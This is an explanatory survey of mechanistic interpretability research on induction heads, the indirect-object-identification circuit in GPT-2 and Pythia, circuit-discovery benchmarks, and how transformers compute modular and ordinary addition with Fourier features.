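An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B and A then appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Researchers found induction heads in transformers that had no special training and were small enough that the researchers could work out the computation from the weights. Heads that behave this way also exist in models with billions of parameters, so they are a good case for studying how much of a finding from a tiny model carries over.

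### From "A B ... A" to B

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied language models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Without MLPs, a model's output is a sum of contributions from different paths through the attention heads, and researchers can analyse each path by multiplying matrices.

Suppose a text mentions "Anna Kowalski" and later contains "Anna" again. If each name is one token, A is "Anna" and B is "Kowalski". Two heads in different layers work together to predict the surname:

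1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Kowalski", it adds the information "preceded by Anna" to the residual stream.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Anna". Its keys depend on the "preceded by" information, so this query matches the key at "Kowalski".
3. The induction head attends to "Kowalski" and copies that token's identity to the current position, which raises the logit of "Kowalski" as the next token.

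If the current token hasn't appeared before, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

The algebra shows why this takes two layers. Let $x_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and let $W$ combine a head's query and key weights. A first-layer head at position $i$ gives position $j$ the score

$$s_{ij}=x_i^\top W x_j,$$

which depends only on the tokens at those two positions. An induction head has to compare the current token with the one just before position $j$. It can't get this from another head in the same layer, because the heads in a layer run in parallel. Once a previous-token head has added $Mx_{j-1}$ to position $j$, however, a second-layer head can compute

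$$s_{ij}=x_i^\top W(x_j+Mx_{j-1})=x_i^\top Wx_j+x_i^\top (WM)\,x_{j-1}.$$

(This leaves out the other heads and whatever the previous-token head added at position $i$.) If $WM$ gives a high score to identical tokens, the last term is large exactly at the positions whose preceding token matches the current one. Elhage and colleagues calculated such matrices from the weights of a two-layer model and found that its induction heads match and copy tokens in this way.

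A one-layer model can only copy more crudely. It can learn that an earlier "Kowalski" makes another "Kowalski" more likely after "Anna", but it has to learn this for each combination of tokens from its training text. An induction head works for any pair of tokens. To test this, the researchers gave the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, although the model could not rely on which words usually follow each other.

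### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same heads in larger models. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They studied 34 models, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Because they couldn't fully work out the circuits of models with MLPs, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit.

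"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets $e^{0.4}\approx1.5$ times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, when the training loss curve also had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

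The timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement. Models might learn to combine layers in general during this window, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j=\sigma k_j+(1-\sigma)k_{j-1}.$$

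Each head has its own value of $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, learned in training. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer should now be enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time from trained small models. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They didn't repeat this on the large models because the compute needed to remove every head in turn grows faster than model size. Their estimated growth rate implies that a model 1,000 times larger needs about 10,000 times as much compute.

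For large models, the researchers relied partly on examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also helped with translation, attending to the matching word in another language. Another head that passed the test could also match patterns. Given lines such as "April fish" and "January bird", each labeled with a number for its type, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These heads show that induction can go beyond literal copying, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on induction.

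Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

A "medium" rating seems generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The researchers had 200 snapshots from the training of each small model but only 14 or 15 from each large one, which makes it harder to tell whether two changes happened together. They also argue that small and large models probably share a mechanism because their measurements look alike, including nearly identical in-context learning scores. But they found that large models gain most of their advantage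 over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text. The score starts at the 50th token and so excludes this gain, which makes it a poor way to detect a mechanism that only large models have.

Even in two-layer models, exact copying is only part of what induction heads do. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested how much of the damage from removing a head could be avoided by replacing its attention pattern with an idealised one instead. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches avoided about 65%, and including longer matches, in which the previous two tokens both repeat, avoided another 10%.

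The circuit can also differ between models. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 can build an induction head in a second way. An earlier head finds the previous "Anna" and copies its position to the current token. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends to "Kowalski". This circuit needs position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has and the 34 models didn't. Both circuits produce the same behaviour, but a researcher who looked only for the two-layer circuit could miss the second one.

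### What the Pythia suite adds

Outside researchers couldn't check these results on the same models, which weren't public, and Olsson and colleagues had trained each model only once. EleutherAI's Pythia suite made this kind of study much easier. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, and a second set of eight on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes can't come from the text.

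Anyone can download 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, 12 of them from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The early checkpoints matter here because, at roughly 2.1 million tokens per step, the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would fall between about steps 1,200 and 2,400. With only a few evenly spaced checkpoints, a researcher would see a model without induction heads and then one that already had them.

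The public data and code also let researchers repeat part of a model's training with changes. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on the benchmark they targeted. They also found that after step 65,000, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms were more common in the training data. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern.

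A single training run per model size can't show whether a result depends on the starting weights or on the order of the text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) therefore added nine runs with new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the text, so these runs can't separate the two causes.

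Final accuracy was similar across seeds except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, which also had sudden jumps in their training loss. Individual answers varied much more. By the end of training, two models of the same size typically agreed at only about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with the same overall ability can therefore get different questions right, so it isn't safe to assume that their internal mechanisms match.

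### When the heads form and where

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used the extra seeds to study heads that attend one token back. The previous-token head in the induction circuit is a head of this kind. Trott tested nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) on sentences from ten stories. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$ in a sentence of $n$ tokens, the head's score is its average attention to the previous token:

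$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1).$$

In all four sizes, the model's highest score began to rise sharply at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every run explained 95% of the variation. The curves of two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they weren't. Any two scores that start low and rise at about the same time will be strongly correlated, so the shared timing of the rise is more informative than the exact correlations. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

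The location of these heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. Finding such a head in one Pythia model therefore helps a researcher predict roughly when one will form in another, but not exactly where. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show whether induction heads use their output.

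*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found similar timing for induction heads themselves. In seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000. In tokens, this is close to the start of the window that Olsson and colleagues had reported for their own models. The match is worse in steps. The Olsson models read about 1 million tokens per step at that stage, half as many as Pythia, so their window ran from about step 2,400 to step 4,800. Two families of models are too few to show that the timing depends on tokens rather than steps, but the approximate timing did carry over from small models to larger ones.

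The position of induction heads in small models didn't carry over to larger ones. In the small attention-only models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed in the last layer. In models with five or six layers and MLPs, more formed in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most formed in the first half of the network. As in the two-layer circuit, an induction head still comes after the head it depends on, but in a deep model it can do so in almost any layer.

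### Function vectors as a rival explanation

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has held up less well, partly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues measured how much the loss falls over the course of a text. Many other researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several solved examples of a task and the model has to solve another. For example, after "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late", which literal copying can't produce because the word isn't in the prompt.

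Todd et al. and Hendel et al. had proposed that models solve such prompts with function vectors, which are compact representations of a task (such as "give the opposite") that certain attention heads extract from the examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

To identify function-vector heads, researchers first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in those prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced a head's output with its average. If this raised the probability of the correct answer, the head must have supplied information about the task. In most of the models, though not in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, adding the combined outputs of the top 2% of heads restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

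Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the 10% or 20% of heads with the highest induction scores also removes many function-vector heads. This may explain why earlier studies, including one of a 66-billion-parameter model, found that removing induction heads seriously harmed few-shot learning.

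Yin and Steinhardt repeated the removals but left the top 2% of the other kind in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage to few-shot accuracy as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest, 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had similar effects. A researcher who studied only that model would have overestimated how much induction heads matter for few-shot learning in larger ones.

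The comparison may favour function-vector heads somewhat, because the researchers selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. Testing on tasks they hadn't used for the selection reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Still, this advantage can't easily explain why removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random ones.

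In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads affected the loss-based measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' claim was about this measure, so the few-shot results don't directly refute it, but they do show that it can't be extended to few-shot learning in larger models. In September 2025, Trott described the role of induction heads in in-context learning as still under debate.

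Induction heads may still help models learn to use examples. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, while function-vector heads emerged much later, at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may help the more complex function-vector mechanism develop, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They also consider that the changing heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. To test the first explanation, they propose removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

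## Circuits in GPT-2 small, tested in larger models

Most tasks take several kinds of attention head working in sequence. The best-known circuit of this sort comes from GPT-2 small, an open model with 12 layers of 12 heads each that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

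The test sentences come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit is 3.56 higher on average, so "Mary" typically gets $e^{3.56}\approx35$ times as much probability as "John".

A simple algorithm solves the task. It lists the names, drops any that appears twice, and outputs the one left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that carry it out.

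| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | attend from the second "John" to "went", which gives the same information |
| S-inhibition heads | carry this information to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
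| Name movers | attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | copy the right name if the name movers are missing |

Unexpectedly, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John" rather than to predict that "went" will follow again.

### Tracing the heads backwards

Wang and colleagues found the groups with path patching, which replaces what one head sends to one target and leaves its other effects unchanged. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so they kept the grammar but lost the information about which name was repeated. A connection matters if patching it lowers the logit difference.

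The researchers first looked for heads that directly affected the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) raised the logit difference, and two later heads lowered it. The three that raised it attended to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59. To check that these three heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. More than 95% of the time, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most strongly, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

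Patching the connections into the name movers' queries then led to four S-inhibition heads, and patching the inputs to those heads led to the duplicate-token and induction heads. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

### Backup heads and three tests

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. The result surprised them, and earlier work on toy networks had shown no sign of it. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too much on any one part. Backup heads make ablation harder to interpret, because a head can be important even if removing it changes little.

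A circuit can therefore look adequate and still leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference of the circuit alone, with all other heads fixed at their average activations.

Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

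Completeness requires the two to stay close when the same heads $K$ are removed from both:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\ \text{should be small for every } K\subseteq C.$$

Suppose a model $M$ contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one of them, $C$, gets a perfect faithfulness score. But removing the components of $C$ from both $C$ and $M$ leaves nothing of $C$, while $M$ still works. For the IOI circuit, the gap in logit difference between the circuit and the model was small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads from both. When they searched one head at a time for the set that produced the largest gap, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

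Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter under some conditions. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads.

A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. The tests also covered only attention heads and left all the MLPs in place, although the model fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

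The explanation did predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above the correct answer, "Mary", 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

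### The same heads in another task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all the circuit's components in GPT-2 medium, the next size up. They then traced the attention heads used for a different task, Colored Objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

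Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) belong to both. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads give the mover heads information about which object the question is about. They replace the three inhibition heads and one negative mover in the IOI circuit. By contrast, a published GPT-2 small circuit for choosing a year later than a given one shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit.

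Merullo and colleagues suspected that the model got colours wrong because its inhibition heads weren't suppressing the wrong options. They forced those heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes. This gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to make the heads attend to them. The negative mover also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so its share of the improvement was almost guaranteed. The better evidence is that the mover heads, which the researchers hadn't changed, then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

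### A stable algorithm with shifting heads

GPT-2 medium is closely related to GPT-2 small. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit in another model family, the Pythia suite, at many points in training. They studied IOI and three other simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model didn't learn IOI. In the others, name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion training tokens, around when the models began to solve the task.

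Individual heads didn't keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 (counting from 0) became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held steady.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured each of its steps separately. For example, they disabled the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers, then divided the effect by the effect of disabling all earlier heads' influence on the name movers. When this share is high, the expected heads account for most of the effect. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed stable through training and were also high in the larger models.

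The larger models differed in some details. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the others do, and larger models tend to have larger circuits. In GPT-2 small, the heads that lower a name's logit reduce the model's confidence in the right answer, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong name. Merullo and colleagues found the same in GPT-2 medium, where the negative mover head contributed more to the logit difference than any other head. GPT-2 small, where researchers first described the circuit, seems to be the exception.

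The Pythia models may be more alike than unrelated models because they share their training text. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, turns a known answer into the right letter on multiple-choice questions. Small models can't do this task. The 7-billion-parameter version picks the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the full model picks it 68% of the time.

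Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, but 32 heads and 13 MLPs account for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct answer letter. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the activations of these 45 components with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. The tools used on GPT-2 small therefore worked on a model about 600 times larger, at least for the last stage of the computation. The researchers traced the earlier stages only in part.

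Lieberum and colleagues then studied what information the "correct letter" heads use. These heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. The researchers could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. That number isn't surprising, because four points, one for each letter, always fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted. They guessed that the dimensions represent "the Nth item in a list", which would work for any set of labels.

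The guess was only partly right. The compressed heads worked as before when the researchers changed the punctuation between answers. They recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads evidently respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the particular letters A to D. Testing only the usual format would have led to too general a description of them.

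### Changes of wording and model family

The IOI circuit also depends on the sentences researchers use to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote seven versions of the task, varying details such as the number of people or the use of the passive. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on related versions, in GPT-2 small and in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 21 pairs of versions tested across the three models, only three had circuits that each worked on the other version. In 14 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in four, neither did. None of the seven pairs in GPT-2 small worked both ways.

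This standard is strict, because Rai and colleagues counted any loss of faithfulness beyond random variation as a failure. Even so, circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, the behavior induction heads are known for, transferred in all nine comparisons.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit may combine several mechanisms. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on remembering which object is in which box. A circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, and most of its connections came from the circuits found for each task separately. High faithfulness on the IOI templates therefore doesn't prove that the model uses one method for all of them.

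On the other hand, two circuits can look different and do the same thing. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the data or settings produce very different circuits. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested subject–verb agreement in five models and found that connections specific to one band of word frequency worked almost as well in other bands. So a list of heads and connections is probably less stable than the computation they perform.

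Comparisons between model families have found both similarities and differences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit in Qwen2.5 whose main features reappeared in four other models, including versions of Gemma and Llama. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) reports that on IOI, removing a single head did at least 80% of the possible damage in each of three Qwen2.5 models, while three Pythia models of similar sizes needed two to five removals to reach that level.

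Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head is in the first layer, which has access only to individual words and so can't choose the name by itself. Disabling attention in that layer also ruins factual recall. The head may perform an early step that many tasks need. If so, the result gives little evidence about where the rest of the IOI circuit is.

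### Whether the best search method stays the best

Researchers now usually find circuits with automated methods, and many of them develop these methods on GPT-2 small. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared such methods across models and tasks. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The researchers keep the top fraction $k$, measure the faithfulness $f(C_k)$ of the resulting circuit, and repeat this for many values of $k$. The score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness:

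$$\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Exact patching changes one connection at a time and measures the effect. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Integrated gradients refines this estimate by averaging the gradients over several steps between the original and the changed input, or between the corresponding activations.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | IOI, Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
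|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The four real methods score almost the same on GPT-2 small, so testing on it can separate a good method from a useless one but can't show which good method is best. Exact patching scores best there but by far the worst of the four on Qwen2.5, perhaps partly because it is slow and Mueller and colleagues therefore ran it on fewer examples. The three gradient methods rank in opposite orders on Qwen2.5 and on the science questions. They tie on IOI in Llama-3.1, so the harder task separated them in that model.

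*CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that switching the type of ablation can also reverse the ranking. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), faithfulness was sometimes higher for the worse of two same-sized circuits found by the same method. Since MIB's score is based on faithfulness, small differences in that score may not mean much.

### One model and one sentence template

GPT-2 small became the default subject because its weights are public, it has only 144 attention heads, and it does well at indirect object identification (IOI). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three reasons for choosing IOI: the answer is a single token, researchers can vary the template in controlled ways, and there is already a literature to compare results with. Patching also needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant detail. These pairs are freely available for IOI, but *CircuitKIT*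 describes obtaining them as the main obstacle to studying new tasks.

Each new study of IOI makes the next one easier and gives researchers less reason to try other tasks. Mueller and colleagues warn that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to methods that improve only on those tasks. Their benchmark includes two less-studied kinds of task partly for this reason, but GPT-2 small is unsuitable for studying them because its accuracy is 10% or less on every benchmark task except IOI. The benchmark's private IOI test uses new names and objects, which guards against memorised words but not against methods that depend on the sentence's form.

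The IOI circuit is also now too famous to serve as a test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because an agent that appears to discover it may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's groups of heads and lists specific ones, though the answer credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

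## Addition: from modular arithmetic to pretrained language models

Researchers found the indirect-object circuit in a pretrained model and then looked for it in others. For addition, they started with a toy model. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, and others then searched for the same algorithm in language models trained on ordinary text. An important difference between the tasks is that modular addition wraps around, so 112 + 1 gives 0, whereas a language model should answer 113.

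### Adding by rotation

Adding hours on a clock is addition modulo 12. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. Each hour on a clock face spans 30°, so 10 o'clock is at 300° and three hours is a turn of 90°. The total is 390°, which points the same way as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The toy network does much the same. It represents a number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w=2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. To add the angles for $a$ and $b$, it uses the identities

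$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

For the meeting, the cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87 at 300°, and 0 and 1 at 90°. The identities give the point (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30°. In the network, the attention and MLP layers compute these products. The output weights then score each possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos w(a+b-c),$$

which equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for every other.

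With a single frequency, the scores are too close together. On the clock, the right answer, 1 o'clock, scores 1, but 12 and 2 both score 0.87. With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. So the network adds up the scores from several frequencies. Suppose the clock had a second dial on which each hour was a turn of 150°. On that dial, 12 and 2 would score −0.87, so their totals would fall to 0, while the right answer's total would rise to 2. The best wrong answers would now be 11 and 3, with a total of 1. The toy network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

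The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits makes the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else reduces the loss by 70%. During training, the network first memorises its training sums and only much later gets new ones right, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation algorithm forms gradually before accuracy on new sums suddenly rises.

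### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar one-layer networks to add modulo 59. They called the rotation algorithm the Clock and found that a standard transformer used it. A network with constant attention, which can't adjust how much weight each token gets, used another algorithm, which they called the Pizza. It also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points:

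$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint of the two inputs lies either at half the angle of their sum or directly opposite. On a clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15° and that of 6 and 7 is at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock, which is the sum of both pairs modulo 12. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the circle like a pizza. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes easier, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute.

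The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are at opposite points of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem, so the network again relies on several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

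This weakness also makes the Pizza algorithm detectable, because its logits depend on the difference between the two numbers as well as their sum. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Changes in width or attention strength could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used neither.

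*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that the two algorithms aren't fundamentally different, because both turn two points on a circle into a third and differ only in the steps between. That is reasonable if the question is which function the network computes, but mechanistic interpretability is largely about the steps between, and in these toy networks they depend on the architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also recounts that one-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. There are therefore several toy algorithms to look for in a language model.

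### Long and short waves in GPT-2 XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, to add pairs of numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of new sums right. For a prompt such as "Put together 15 and 93", they converted the output of each attention and MLP block into logits for every number from 0 to 520. They then used Fourier analysis to split the curve formed by these logits into waves of different lengths.

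The short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 can raise the logit of every even number, including the correct answer, 108. Waves of period 10 favour numbers that end in 8. These waves can't distinguish 108 from 98, but long waves can, because they favour numbers of roughly the right size. Long waves are poor at separating neighbouring numbers, though. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is less than 0.01% lower at 107, while a wave of period 10 with the same peak is 19% lower.

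To test whether the model uses both, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either kind of wave and measured accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. The MLPs therefore supply most of the information about size, and attention most of the information about the last digit. But the MLPs can partly make up for the loss of short waves in attention, since accuracy falls much further when short waves are missing from both.

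The researchers also trained the same architecture on the same sums, starting from random weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy, its errors were often off by one, and it showed no prominent short waves. GPT-2 small reached only 53.95% when trained from scratch. When the researchers gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% with each of five seeds. Pretraining on text had evidently produced a useful representation of numbers, which the rest of the network could quickly learn to use.

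A toy can mislead even when its task looks similar to what language models do. Ordinary addition looks like a closer match than addition modulo 113, but Zhou and colleagues' networks trained only on ordinary addition showed no short waves. A researcher who had used them as the toy would have had no reason to expect short waves in a pretrained model. The result may not hold for all such networks. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that whether models trained from scratch on addition develop periodic structure depends on the tokenizer, and that the optimizer also affects the result when each number is a single token.

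Fine-tuning didn't create the waves in GPT-2 XL, because they also appear in GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models that were given four worked examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned. Zhou and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add in a similar way, since all their errors were multiples of 10. This evidence is much weaker, because forgetting to carry in column addition also gives answers that are off by a multiple of 10.

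### A helix in three larger models

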